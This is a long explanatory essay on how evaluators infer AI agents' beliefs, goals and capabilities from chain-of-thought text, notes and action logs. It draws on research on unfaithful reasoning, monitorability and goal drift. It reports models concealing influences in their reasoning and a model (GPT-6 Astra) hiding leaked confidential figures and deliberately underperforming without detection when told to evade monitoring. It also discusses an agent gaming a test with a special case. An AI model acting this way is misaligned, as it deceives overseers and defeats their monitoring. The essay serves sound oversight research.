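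The gap depended on the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, 58.8% of cases acknowledged it in both the reasoning and the answer, but when the hint was classed as unethical, 62.7% acknowledged it only in the reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports a larger gap for GPT-OSS-120B, which acknowledged hints in 93.0% of its reasoning texts and 0.0% of its answers. Those figures come from keyword counts, so they are rough.

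These results apply to the full reasoning text. Users of closed models usually can't see that text and instead get a summary written to report on it.

### What models leave out

A reasoning text is faithful if it accurately represents what led the model to its answer. Researchers rarely know everything that led to an answer, so they usually add an influence of their own by putting a clue in the prompt, for instance that a Stanford professor favours option A. If the model switches to A, they check whether the reasoning mentions the professor.

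An agent's reasoning text often leaves out things that influenced its answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a prominent line of work, much of it from 2025, in which models rarely mentioned clues or biases that had strongly influenced them. Anthropic reported unfaithful reasoning of this kind for Claude 3.7 and Claude 4. Even so, *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought treated it as a way to interpret the model.

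The results of these tests vary too much between models and clues for a single rate to summarise them. When the clue is the professor's opinion, *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* gives the reasoning model QwQ 32B a score of 81.7%, and Qwen 2.5 72B, an ordinary instruction-tuned model, 43.9%. The paper also counts a model as unfaithful when it keeps its correct answer and doesn't mention the clue. That seems harsh, because a clue that didn't change the answer may not have influenced the model.

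The tests also depend on models using the clues they are given. Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4 did so much less often than earlier models, which made the assessment less informative. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* disputes that the method has stopped working.

### When the task needs the text

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) argues that chain of thought is worth reading even when it is unfaithful. METR, which tests AI models, treats it as a scratchpad for problems that take several steps, and expects it to be most informative when the model needs it to solve the problem. A model can do only a limited number of steps in sequence before it writes its next token, so if a problem takes more steps than that, some intermediate results have to pass through the text in some form.

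To test this, METR took difficult maths questions that a model had failed in all ten attempts and gave the model a clue to the answer. If the model then got the question right, it had almost certainly used the clue. The 131 clues ranged from a plain statement of the answer to puzzles buried in an email exchange. METR measured how likely each model was to solve a clue without reasoning, and counted a clue as requiring reasoning if that probability was 1% or less.

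Among 21,272 trajectories with clues that required reasoning, METR found three in which the model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue. When METR applied a stricter standard, which required the model to acknowledge the clue, the reasoning was not reliably faithful even for complex clues. In one of METR's made-up examples, a model adds and multiplies exactly as the clue requires but claims to have seen the sum in a dream.

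A single reasoning text can therefore contain both working text and reporting text. In METR's example, the sum is working text because the model needs it to get the answer. The dream is reporting text because it describes where the sum came from, and the answer would be the same without it. An evaluator can trust the steps more than the model's account of why it took them.

METR also had a model read the reasoning and guess whether the solver had used a clue. The model caught 99.3% of the cases where the solver had used one, and correctly judged that no clue was used in 96.2% of the trajectories without one. Its success rate was still 99% for clues that needed no reasoning, so reasoning text can be informative even when it is incomplete. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time, so METR had to use a rather unnatural prompt to get the models to use them. METR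 worried that this prompt also made the models mention the clues more often.

Bürger and colleagues show that necessity for the task isn't enough. They distinguish four levels:

| Level | What the model needs the reasoning for |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | Possibly nothing, so the text may justify an answer the model already had |
| 1 | Reaching the answer |
| 2 | Processing the particular influence that the reader wants to detect |
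| 3 | Several consecutive steps devoted mainly to that influence |

In one of their tasks, Qwen3-8B diagnosed thyroid conditions from patient records, and they deleted one item at a time. Let $p_1$ be the share of correct diagnoses with the item in the record and $p_0$ the share without it. The fraction of correct diagnoses that the item must have influenced is at least

$$R = \frac{\max(0,\;p_1 - p_0)}{p_1}.$$

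If the model is right 50% of the time with the item and 40% without it, the item influenced at least a fifth of the correct answers.

The experiment included only cases in which the model gave the correct diagnosis a probability below 1% when it had to answer without reasoning, so it was unlikely to have known the answer in advance and made up a justification. Even so, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and the item labelled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never gave either as a reason.

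The researchers tested whether the model took the patient's sex into account only after it had done its reasoning. They took reasoning written without the item, found the point where the model had settled on an answer, and inserted the item there. This produced about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the other item. Most of the influence therefore seems to have worked through the reasoning, even though the reasoning did not give either item as a reason.

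This doesn't contradict METR's result. A model has to solve a puzzle in an email step by step, but a patient's sex can slightly bias many steps without needing a separate step. Bürger and colleagues suspect that reasoning becomes reliable at level 3 if the influence needs enough consecutive steps. They tested models with at most 31 billion parameters, on tasks that didn't involve misbehaviour.

If an agent traced an error through five functions to parser.py, its reasoning would probably include those steps, but if it opened date.py because the filename resembled the test's name, its reasoning might well contain another explanation, or none.

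### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

Monitorability is how accurately a reader can predict some property of an agent's behaviour from its records. Reasoning can be unfaithful in places and still be good enough for making such predictions.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, acknowledges that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the main monitorability evaluations in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra performed a task and another model answered a question about Astra's behavior, such as whether a hint had influenced it. The second model received only Astra's reasoning, only its actions and outputs, or everything.

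Readers of the reasoning did worse with Astra than with Sol for most lengths of text. Much of the gap arose because Astra wrote less, sometimes little or nothing. When OpenAI compared texts of similar length, the gap narrowed, and in some tests it largely closed for the longer texts. But in a set of health questions that included a patient's opinion, the opinion shifted Astra's answers while its reasoning gave a rationale that looked independent of that opinion. Bürger and colleagues found much the same in a far smaller model.

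Readers of the actions and outputs did better with Astra than with Sol. On the same health questions, Astra's final answers cited the patient's opinion more often than Sol's, so a final answer can sometimes reveal an influence that the reasoning hides. In another test, readers caught Astra's leaks of confidential figures more often than Sol's because Astra hid the figures in conspicuous places. OpenAI notes that Astra was no less inclined to hide the leaks, only worse at it.

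According to OpenAI's overview, its concerns are based largely on tests in which Astra was told to evade monitoring. In some of these, Astra deliberately underperformed without being caught. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text. However, the drop in the main evaluations happened without any such instruction, so adversarial testing can't explain it.

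The argument from necessity also weakens as models improve. Astra can do many more tasks without writing any reasoning than earlier models could, and OpenAI cites UK AISI tests suggesting that the length of such tasks may have grown about tenfold. The 2025 models needed written reasoning to solve METR's clues, but a newer model might solve some of them without it, so an evaluator has to test again for each model whether a task requires written reasoning.

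### Replacing the reasoning

*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) tested whether an agent's actions depend on its reasoning in a task where the correct action keeps changing. The agent had to archive unlocked log files without touching locked ones. After its second, fourth and sixth commands, the system announced that one file's lock had switched, but not whether the file was now locked. The initial lock states and all the announcements stayed in the context, so the agent could always work out which files were locked.

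They ran two open-weight models with and without reasoning, and counted what share of the agent's attempts to move or delete a file were aimed at a locked one:

| Model | No reasoning | Reasoning at each step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.8% | 1.4% to 2.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 15.2% | 3.4% to 4.8% |

The ranges cover three versions of the reasoning agent, which kept all, some or none of their earlier reasoning. Keeping earlier reasoning made little difference to violations in eight-step runs, but in sixteen-step runs it lowered Qwen3-8B's violation rate from 4.6% to 1.7%.

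The content of the reasoning mattered. With the same saved histories, Qwen3-8B's own reasoning reduced the rate from 49% to 6%. An equal number of dots had almost no effect, and a correct table of every lock reduced it only to 32%. An agent can therefore have the right facts in its context and still act against them.

The researchers then took pairs of histories that differed in whether one file started out locked, and swapped the reasoning. With its own reasoning, Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file in 114 pairs. With reasoning written for the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43. When they kept the reasoning the same and changed only the history, its choice changed in at most two pairs. (In a harder version, where the lock had switched since the start, Qwen3-8B still followed the swapped reasoning but Qwen3.5-9B mostly didn't.)

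They also tried changing only the sentences about the lock. This altered the action in just one pair. The edited text still contained the original plan, which the agent apparently followed. In this experiment, a sentence such as "alpha.log is locked" had little effect on its own, though it is where a reader would naturally look for the agent's belief.

Asking the agent would have been no better. When Qwen3-8B answered without reasoning, its answers about locks were almost perfect for files that hadn't switched since their value last appeared in the context. For files that had switched an odd number of times, its answers favoured the old value (AUC 0.28, where guessing gives 0.5). Altering activations at different points in the text showed that the answer depended mostly on the words of the question, while the action depended more on the history.

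This was a small task with two models from one developer. The result is strong evidence that reasoning can be working text, but it doesn't show how often that is true in other agents.

### When notes replace the history

Notes matter most when the events they describe are no longer in the agent's context. This happens when a harness shortens a long context, often to a summary. *Slipstream* (2026) describes this step, called compaction, as one that agent systems routinely trigger in long runs, well before the context is full. In *AutoCompact* (2026), the agent itself decides when to compact, then continues with the original task text and a summary written by the model.

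After that, an evaluator has to judge the agent's actions against the summary. If the agent repeats a search it ran an hour ago, that may be because it has no record of the first result rather than because it doubts it.

Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, measured how much of the history's influence a summary preserves. Their agent used simulated apps. At each decision point, they sampled 24 possible next actions from several versions of the context and compared them with the actions the agent chose when it had the full history. The distance runs from 0 for identical choices to 1:

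| What the agent had of recent events | Distance from full-history choices |
| --- | --- |
| The original text, after an older summary | 0.149 |
| An updated summary | 0.233 |
| Nothing beyond the older summary | 0.289 |

By this measure, the updated summary recovered about 40% of what the original text would have added. Summaries also made it harder for the agent to recognise that it had finished. With the smallest contexts in that test, the agent stopped at the right point in 44.6% of samples with a summary and 66.6% with the full history. It did so in 77.2% when the oldest text was cut off instead of summarised, so lost information can't fully explain why summaries made stopping less accurate.

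A note can also go out of date. Mouseli and Moayedi selected 75 cases in which an agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked and a later event locked it. When Qwen3-8B didn't reason just before acting, it moved the newly locked file in 31 cases with its notes in the context and in 10 without them. Reasoning just before acting made the agent respond more to the event, but Qwen3-8B still moved the file in 21 cases with its notes present.

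When an agent acts on a stale note, the note is decent evidence of what the agent believed, even when its context contained the information needed to correct the note. But agents don't always follow their notes. In one group of tests in *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the agent retrieved the correct, latest value in 55 episodes and acted on it in 30. *STALE* (2026), a benchmark of 400 situations in which new information undermines an old memory, finds that models can recognise a memory as outdated and still not apply the update. It also finds them very susceptible to questions that presuppose the old information. An agent that had already stopped blaming parser.py might therefore still give an explanation if an evaluator asked, "Why is parser.py at fault?"

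Some notes are weak evidence of what an agent believes because the agent copied them from another source. If a project's instruction file warns that parser.py is unreliable, an agent may copy the warning into its notes without checking it. The same wording would then appear at an earlier step in the assembled context. Notes written for a reader can also be weak evidence. If a user asks for a progress log, the agent may write confident entries to suit the format, and a handover note may list only the problems the agent expects the next person to care about.

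### The edited-note test

An evaluator can test whether a note is working text by changing it in a replay and seeing whether the agent's later actions change. The test needs three groups of replays: one with the original note, one with an edited note, and one without the note.

In the invented run, the edited note could blame date.py instead of parser.py. The effect of the edit would be

$$\Delta = P(\text{opens parser.py first} \mid \text{note blames parser.py}) - P(\text{opens parser.py first} \mid \text{note blames date.py}).$$

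The evaluator has to edit the note everywhere it appears. Besides the file, the note is in the tool call that wrote it, which is still in the context, and the reasoning just before that call may contain the same claim. If the provider encrypts the reasoning, an outside evaluator can't edit that copy, so the test may underestimate the note's effect.

Hagar ran a test of this kind by varying a stored note about the user while keeping the search results fixed. A stated preference for a publisher had a large effect. A note that the user distrusted mainstream media also raised citations of sources with misinformation or conspiracy theories by 6.3 percentage points, even though it didn't ask for such sources.

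Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment of this kind in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, with 13 models and nine sets of tasks. Their agents reused experience from earlier tasks, either as full trajectories or as short lessons. The researchers emptied or shuffled the trajectories, or swapped in ones from unrelated tasks. They corrupted the lessons, or replaced them with irrelevant ones or meaningless symbols.

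Damaging the trajectories usually lowered the success rate substantially, while damaging the lessons mostly made little difference. In one system that provided only lessons, removing them reduced success on four kinds of web task, but replacing them with irrelevant text or symbols hardly did. The agent seemed to benefit from having a block of text, whatever it contained. Comparing runs with and without a note can therefore suggest that an agent used the note's content when it didn't, so the test also needs runs with an edited note.

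Zhao and colleagues mainly measured success, so they may have missed cases where an agent's behaviour changed but its result did not. They attribute part of the agents' indifference to vague lessons, and part to tasks that the model could already do from its training. A note that a particular file is at fault is much more specific than those lessons. The note's wording could also matter. For agents without current reasoning, Mouseli and Moayedi found that retained sentences with action words prevented more violations than sentences that only stated a lock's value, most clearly in Qwen3.5-9B. Similarly, "Fix parser.py first" might have a larger effect than "parser.py is at fault".

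If editing an agent's note changes its later actions, the note's content influenced them. That doesn't show that the agent believed the original note when it wrote it, since it would also follow a note that the evaluator invented. If the edit changes nothing, the agent may still have believed what it wrote, because other evidence, such as error output, might have led it to the same conclusion without the note.

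### Why the note and the edit disagree

Several explanations fit the invented run, and different records would support each of them:

| Explanation | Record to check | What would support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent changed its mind | Full reasoning text at steps 4 and 5 | A new reason to blame date.py |
| The note went out of date | File changes and messages after step 3 | Somebody repaired parser.py |
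| The agent copied the note | Assembled context at step 3 | The same claim in an instruction file or old memory |
| The agent wrote the note for a reader | Instructions about the notes file | A request for a progress log |

In the last two cases the note may have had no function in the run, which the edited-note test can check. The agent never reopened its notes file, but that doesn't show the note had no function, because its text stayed in the agent's context. The agent may also have believed the note all along and patched date.py to get the test to pass, in which case the open question is what its goal was.

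An explanation of why an agent changed its mind has to fit the order of events. The agent couldn't have read anything in date.py before opening it, so either it had already begun to doubt the note, or it opened the file for another reason and changed its mind while reading. If the agent wrote any reasoning text at step 4, that text could show which happened.

The possibility of a change of mind also affects the calculation, because the note is evidence about step 3 and the edit is evidence about step 5. Suppose the note makes it 75% likely that the agent blamed parser.py when it wrote it. If its belief couldn't change, the five-to-one evidence from its later actions would make it 63% likely that it blamed date.py, as before. Now suppose that an agent that blamed parser.py has a 40% chance of switching once it has read date.py, and that one that blamed date.py doesn't switch. The probability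 that it still blamed parser.py just before the edit is $0.75 \times 0.6 = 0.45$, and the probability that it blamed date.py by then is

$$\frac{5 \times 0.55}{5 \times 0.55 + 0.45} \approx 86\%.$$

The 40% is made up, but leaving it out amounts to assuming that reading the file could not have changed the agent's mind.

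## Inferring goals from what the agent does

If the agent in the invented run blamed parser.py all along and patched date.py anyway, it probably wanted the test to pass more than it wanted the bug fixed. The test passes either way, so the outcome doesn't show which it wanted more. The two goals would have led the agent to act differently in other circumstances.

More precisely, a goal is an outcome that an agent adjusts its behaviour to reach when circumstances change. Suppose somebody had switched off the check inside the test, so that it passed before the agent edited anything. An agent whose goal was only a passing test would stop there, while one whose goal was to repair the fault would keep looking for it.

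An evaluator can confuse the goal an agent pursues with several other things:

| | In the invented run | How to identify it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assigned goal | Find the cause of the failure and fix it | Read the instructions the agent received |
| Goal pursued | Perhaps only a passing test | Change the situation so that the candidate goals require different actions |
| Instrumental goal, wanted for something else | Getting the test to run at all | Remove the need for it and see whether the agent still seeks it |
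| Recurring side effect | Each test run adds a line to a log file | Prevent it and see whether the agent makes up for it |

Even the assigned goal can be unclear. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) gave agents one goal in the system prompt (the standing instructions) and the opposite goal in a user message. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run, but Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently followed the user. An evaluator who read only the system prompt might conclude that Gemini had a goal of its own, when it was following the user's instruction.

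An agent can also keep pursuing an instrumental goal when doing so no longer serves the task, even though each action can look reasonable on its own. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that keep searching a topic after they have found the key information, and checker agents that reject results that already meet the task's goal.

### A key without a door

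In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent wanted something only as a means to its goal. The agent, gpt-oss-20b, moved across a text grid towards a goal square, and in one version it needed a key to open a door on the way. It collected the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs, but an agent that wanted the key for its own sake could have done the same.

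The researchers then removed the door. The agent collected the key in only 17% of runs, so it had mostly wanted the key to open the door. But the key still attracted it a little. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, compared with about half for an agent with no preference between the routes. The system prompt explained what keys and doors were, which may have suggested to the agent that the key mattered.

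Failure to reach an outcome is weak evidence that an agent doesn't want it. In the same study, the agent chose the best move less often as the grids got larger and had more walls, probably because those grids were harder. The researchers therefore also compared its performance on equally difficult versions of a grid, which they made by mirroring it, rotating it, or swapping the start and the goal. The agent did about equally well on every version. Since a swap reverses the required route, this is decent evidence that the agent adjusts its moves to where the goal is.

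### Why many goals fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods that work backwards from behaviour to a reward function, which gives each state or action a number for how much the agent wants it. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. (A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each state.)

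An agent's behaviour is always optimal under many different reward functions. For example, if the reward is the same constant everywhere, no action is better than any other, so every policy is optimal, including whatever the agent did. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* calls such solutions silly, but nothing in the behaviour rules them out. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect information about optimal behaviour doesn't determine the reward.

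A constant reward is fairly easy to rule out if the observer assumes, as Baker and colleagues did, that the agent takes better actions more often. Under a constant reward, such an agent would act randomly, so consistent behaviour in the record is evidence against one. Cao and colleagues offer a solution to the problem for agents of roughly this kind.

Okcu and colleagues made the same assumption when they estimated what their grid agent valued. A state can score highly because it is on the way to the key, so the estimates mix what the agent ultimately wants with what it wants as a means.

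Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens without any assumption about how the agent errs. They describe an agent by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward into a policy $\pi$, so that $\pi = p(R)$. For any policy and any reward, some planner connects the two. The invented run could come from any of these pairs:

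- The agent wants a working program and plans sensibly.
- The agent wants nothing, and its planner produces these actions whatever the reward.
- The agent wants to perform exactly the actions it performed, and its planner picks whatever pays best immediately.
- The agent wants a broken program, and its planner always chooses the actions that serve its reward worst.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out explanations in which the agent wants nothing, or wants only to take the actions it takes. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Any pair that fits the behaviour contains enough information to reproduce the policy, so its program can't be much shorter than the policy's. These explanations add only a few lines to the policy, so they are among the simplest available.

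Simplicity also can't tell sensible repair from failed sabotage. To turn one into the other, it is enough to reverse the sign of the reward and reverse the planner, which hardly changes the length:

$$K(-p, -R) \approx K(p, R).$$

Here $K$ is the length of the shortest description, and $-p$ is the planner that treats every reward as its opposite. More data wouldn't help, because the argument holds even when the observer knows what the agent would do in every state.

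Armstrong and Mindermann, writing about people, also conjecture that a sensible account of a person is more complicated than the degenerate ones, because it has to include all the person's biases. This seems less convincing for an agent that plans well, because a short reward function might explain everything it does. The problem of the reversed sign remains for any agent.

### What an observer can add

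The argument shows that an observer needs some assumption that the log doesn't supply, but not that all such assumptions are equally good. To rule out the possibility that an agent attempted sabotage and failed, an evaluator has to assume that agents are better than chance at getting what they want. Developers train agents to complete tasks, which is a reason to accept this assumption even though the log can't prove it.

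An evaluator can also limit the possible goals to a fixed list. *GRAIL* (2026) defines goal recognition this way, as choosing among a fixed set of candidate goals after seeing part of what an agent did. This is much easier than recovering an unrestricted reward function, but it can still be difficult. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, the best model tested picked the right goal 14% of the time after seeing a tenth of an agent's path, 36% after half of it and 56% after all of it. Another drawback is that the probabilities of the listed goals add up to 1 even if the true goal isn't among them.

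Other restrictions concern the reward itself. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a condition that makes the reward exactly identifiable, namely that the observer knows some policy whose expected reward is zero in every state. In a coding task, the observer could assume that leaving the program alone is worth nothing to the agent, but would still have to justify that assumption.

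Observing an agent in varied situations helps to distinguish goals that would produce the same behaviour in one of them. According to Arghal and colleagues, an observer who designs the environments can in principle identify an agent's goal by experiment. But this requires the agent to see everything relevant, maximise its reward perfectly and generalise perfectly to new environments, which they consider unlikely for agents built on language models. An agent that wanted to fail but was consistently bad at it would look competent in every situation, so varying the situations would not reveal its goal.

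An evaluator can vary a software agent's situation by restoring a saved run and changing one thing. In the invented run, the evaluator could continue copies from step 4 with a second test that exposes the same fault using a different date. If the agent's edit makes only the original test pass, that is evidence for the narrower goal, although the agent may have tried to fix the fault and failed.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

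MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how well a goal predicts what a system does. Their approach applies Dennett's interpretationism to goals. Let $\pi$ be the system's actual policy and $U$ a candidate utility function, which gives each outcome a value. Maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U} \mathbb{E}_\pi \left[\sum_D \left(\log \pi'(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right].$$

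$D$ is a decision, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is the information it depends on, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options. The set $\Pi_U$ contains models of agents that pursue $U$, covering every possible degree of success. Each model is as random as possible for its degree of success, so that it adds no other assumptions about the agent. The formula takes the score of the model that best predicts the actual decisions and subtracts the score that random guessing would get.

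In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on the left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best model also predicts a move towards the cheese with probability 0.8, which gives

$$0.8 \log 0.8 + 0.2 \log 0.2 - \log 0.5 \approx -0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.$$

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because the goal predicts its moves equally well in reverse. (MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.)

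The score measures evidence against random behaviour. At 0.19 per trial, twelve independent trials would typically favour the cheese hypothesis over random movement by about ten to one. The same trials might not favour it over another goal. If a warm lamp always stood next to the cheese, the mouse would get the same score for the lamp.

MEG can also be high for a goal that is too narrow. MacDermott and colleagues tested optimal policies on a 4-by-10 grid while enlarging the rewarded area. The score for the true goal fell, because a larger target is easier to reach by accident. But the score for the utility function that best predicted the behaviour stayed high, because the policies always went to the nearest rewarded squares and so appeared to be aiming for those squares in particular. Similarly, an agent that fixes three bugs by editing date.py could appear to have editing date.py as its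 goal.

A high score for goal-directedness towards an outcome doesn't mean that the agent wants the outcome for its own sake. MacDermott and colleagues prove that when an agent's decisions can affect an outcome only through an intermediate variable, the score for that variable is at least as high as the score for the outcome. A coding agent's edits can fix or break a program only by changing the contents of its files, so the agent will appear at least as directed towards those contents as towards a working program.

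An ordinary log isn't enough to calculate MEG. It records what the agent did, but the models in $\Pi_U$ also depend on what would have followed from other actions, so the evaluator has to be able to run different policies in the same environment. The calculation may also be intractable when an agent can issue any command at each step. The evaluator also has to choose which outcomes to consider. If the outcomes include the agent's own actions, any deterministic agent can get the maximum score, so MacDermott and colleagues say it wouldn't be very informative to score a language model on the text it writes.

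### Goals that change during a run

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned goal over time. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had four models from 2024 manage a simulated stock portfolio. The system prompt told the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent then received news articles and emails that encouraged it to pursue the other aim, but none directly instructed it to change its goal.

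They compared each run with one that had no such pressure. If $\phi_b$ is the share of the available budget that the agent invested in line with its goal in the unpressured run, and $\phi_e$ is the share under pressure, the drift score is

$$GD = \max(0,\; \phi_b - \phi_e).$$

An agent that falls from 80% to 60% gets a drift score of 0.2. When the prompt simply stated the goal, average scores over 20 random seeds ranged across models from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the low-emissions goal. Telling the agent to ignore everything else reduced drift significantly in every case. Some of the measured drift may therefore be a fair reading of a vague instruction, since a fund manager told to maximise profit may still give some weight to emissions.

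In another experiment, the agent first had to pursue profit as a means to its real goal of lower emissions, then notice when to switch. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even when the temporary phase lasted 64 steps. In the hardest conditions, however, it was slow to sell a few it already held. All four models were worse at selling old stocks than at choosing new ones, although their instructions told them to do both, so an evaluator who looked only at purchases would have missed much of the drift.

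Arike and colleagues suspect that agents copy the pattern of their earlier actions. When they replaced the temporary phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token, most drift disappeared, so distance from the instructions doesn't explain the drift well. When they replaced the agents' earlier replies with random strings, drift scores rose. But an agent that copies random strings can't call its trading tools, so it would score as having drifted whatever its goal was. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the relevant correlations weren't significant.

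The agents also stated their goals when asked at the end of the runs. Models that drifted more named the wrong goal more often. The question came too late to affect the trades, but the answers aren't independent confirmation of the drift, because each agent's trades were in its context and it may simply have described them.

Menon and colleagues repeated the trading experiments with newer models, mostly from 2025. Under pressure alone, these models drifted almost not at all over 30 steps. The researchers then gave each model the log of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and had it continue for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the assigned goal. Every model continued the same run, so the effect could depend partly on that run's details. In a second setting, where agents ordered an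 emergency-room queue by insurance status, most models recovered from the inherited drift.

An agent can therefore act as though it had a goal because its context is full of somebody else's actions. Menon and colleagues also changed the goal in the system prompt after 15 steps without announcing it. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. They may have missed the change, or noticed it and carried on anyway. Their trades would look the same in either case, so an observer has to infer belief and goal together, as in the invented run.

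*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) argues that a single drift score also combines at least two kinds of failure. Sometimes the intention is missing from the agent's later contexts, and sometimes it is there but the model loses track of which object it concerns. An evaluator who has the assembled context can at least check whether the intention was still in it.

### Agents without a task

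Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, told agents in their prompt that they had no external task and could do what they wanted. Each of the six models had three runs of ten cycles, and each cycle began with the agent's notes from the previous cycle. The agents could store memories and send messages to a human operator.

Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. The agent set itself a project, such as designing an algorithm, in seven runs. It ran experiments on its own thinking in four and wrote philosophy about its own nature in the other seven. GPT-5 and o3 set themselves projects in all six of their combined runs, and Claude Opus 4.1 wrote philosophy in all three of its runs.

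These results suggest that models have stable tendencies, which is a weaker claim than saying they have goals. Szeider set a low temperature, between 0 and 0.2, so three runs of one model would resemble each other anyway. The prompt may also have shaped the patterns. It described the agent as designed for "continuous exploration", called its final response a private note to itself, and told it to choose what to explore.

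The experiment also put few obstacles in the agents' way, so it seldom tested whether they would adjust to reach an outcome. In one exception, an o3 agent wrote a program to test its algorithm but had no tool to run it, so it worked through the program in text and found four bugs. This is some evidence that it wanted the program to work.

No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to continue beyond its session. The agents could have messaged the operator to ask, so the fact that they didn't is mild evidence about what they wanted. The lack of attempts to continue is weaker evidence, because they had no tool that could have kept them running.

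### Diagnostic steps

A diagnostic step is a point in a run where two candidate goals predict different actions. Suppose the agent takes action $a_t$ after history $h_t$. The likelihood ratio for goal $G_1$ over goal $G_2$ is

$$\Lambda_t = \frac{P(a_t \mid h_t, G_1)}{P(a_t \mid h_t, G_2)}.$$

The observer starts with the initial odds and multiplies them by this ratio at every step. An action equally likely under both goals has a ratio of 1, so it leaves the odds unchanged.

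Consider a longer version of the invented run, with 40 steps. The agent wants either to fix the bug or only to make the visible test pass. In 37 steps, it lists files, reads code, runs the failing test and corrects typing errors, all of which fit both goals equally. The other three steps are diagnostic, with these assumed likelihoods:

| Action | If it wants to fix the bug | If it wants the test to pass | Ratio |
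| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runs the full test suite | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 |
| Writes a new test for a due date in February | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3 |
| Adds a special case for the date in the failing test | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The whole record therefore gives

$$1^{37} \times 4 \times 3 \times 0.5 = 6.$$

The evidence favours a real repair over the narrower goal by only 6 to 1. An evaluator who started with even odds would put the probability that the agent was aiming for a real repair at 86%, and one who started at 4 to 1 for the narrower goal would put it at 60%. Another 400 steps of reading files and running the same test would change neither probability, so even a long log can provide very little evidence about the agent's goal.

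The calculation is also fragile because the log is long. If the evaluator is slightly wrong about the 37 routine steps, and each is really 5% less likely under the repair goal, their combined ratio is $0.95^{37} \approx 0.15$, which would cancel the other evidence almost exactly. Nobody can estimate so precisely how likely an agent is to read a file, so an evaluator should be suspicious of a strong conclusion that comes from hundreds of nearly neutral steps.

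As with the unopened file, the evaluator has to avoid counting related actions twice. An agent that has just run the full suite may be more likely to write a new test, whichever goal it has. If that lowers the ratio for the new test from 3 to 1.5, the combined ratio falls to 3 to 1. Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the agent had the same goal throughout. If the special case came last, the agent may have started by looking for a proper repair and then settled for a passing test.

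Arike and colleagues needed to score only 10 to 30 steps of each run because their two goals required buying different stocks, so almost every purchase was evidence of which goal the agent was pursuing. In the grid experiment, the key helped distinguish between goals only after the researchers removed the door. In ordinary work, a sensible agent often does the same things for quite different reasons, so an evaluator may have to create a step that distinguishes between those reasons in a copy of the run.

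For example, the evaluator could restore the run to a point before the edit and change the failing test so that it passes while the program still prints a wrong due date. Suppose an agent that wants to fix the bug would keep working 90% of the time, and one that only wants the test to pass would do so 15% of the time. If a single restored copy keeps working, that favours the repair goal by 6 to 1, the same ratio as the whole 40-step log gives. Running a hundred copies would show how often this agent keeps working, but not whether the assumed rates of 90% and 15% are right.

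## Inferring capabilities from the record of a run

In the invented run, the agent edited date.py and every test passed. If the edit corrected how the program calculates due dates, the run is good evidence that the agent can fix this kind of bug. If the agent only added a special case for the date in the test, the run shows that it can make a test pass, which is a different capability. The score is the same either way, so an evaluator has to read the edit to tell which capability the run shows.

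Performance is what an agent did in the recorded runs, while capability is what it can do when it tries. If an agent succeeds without a shortcut or a lucky guess, it had the ability to do the task. A recorded failure may mean that the agent lacked the ability, but a missing tool, a wrong grade or a refusal to try could also explain it.

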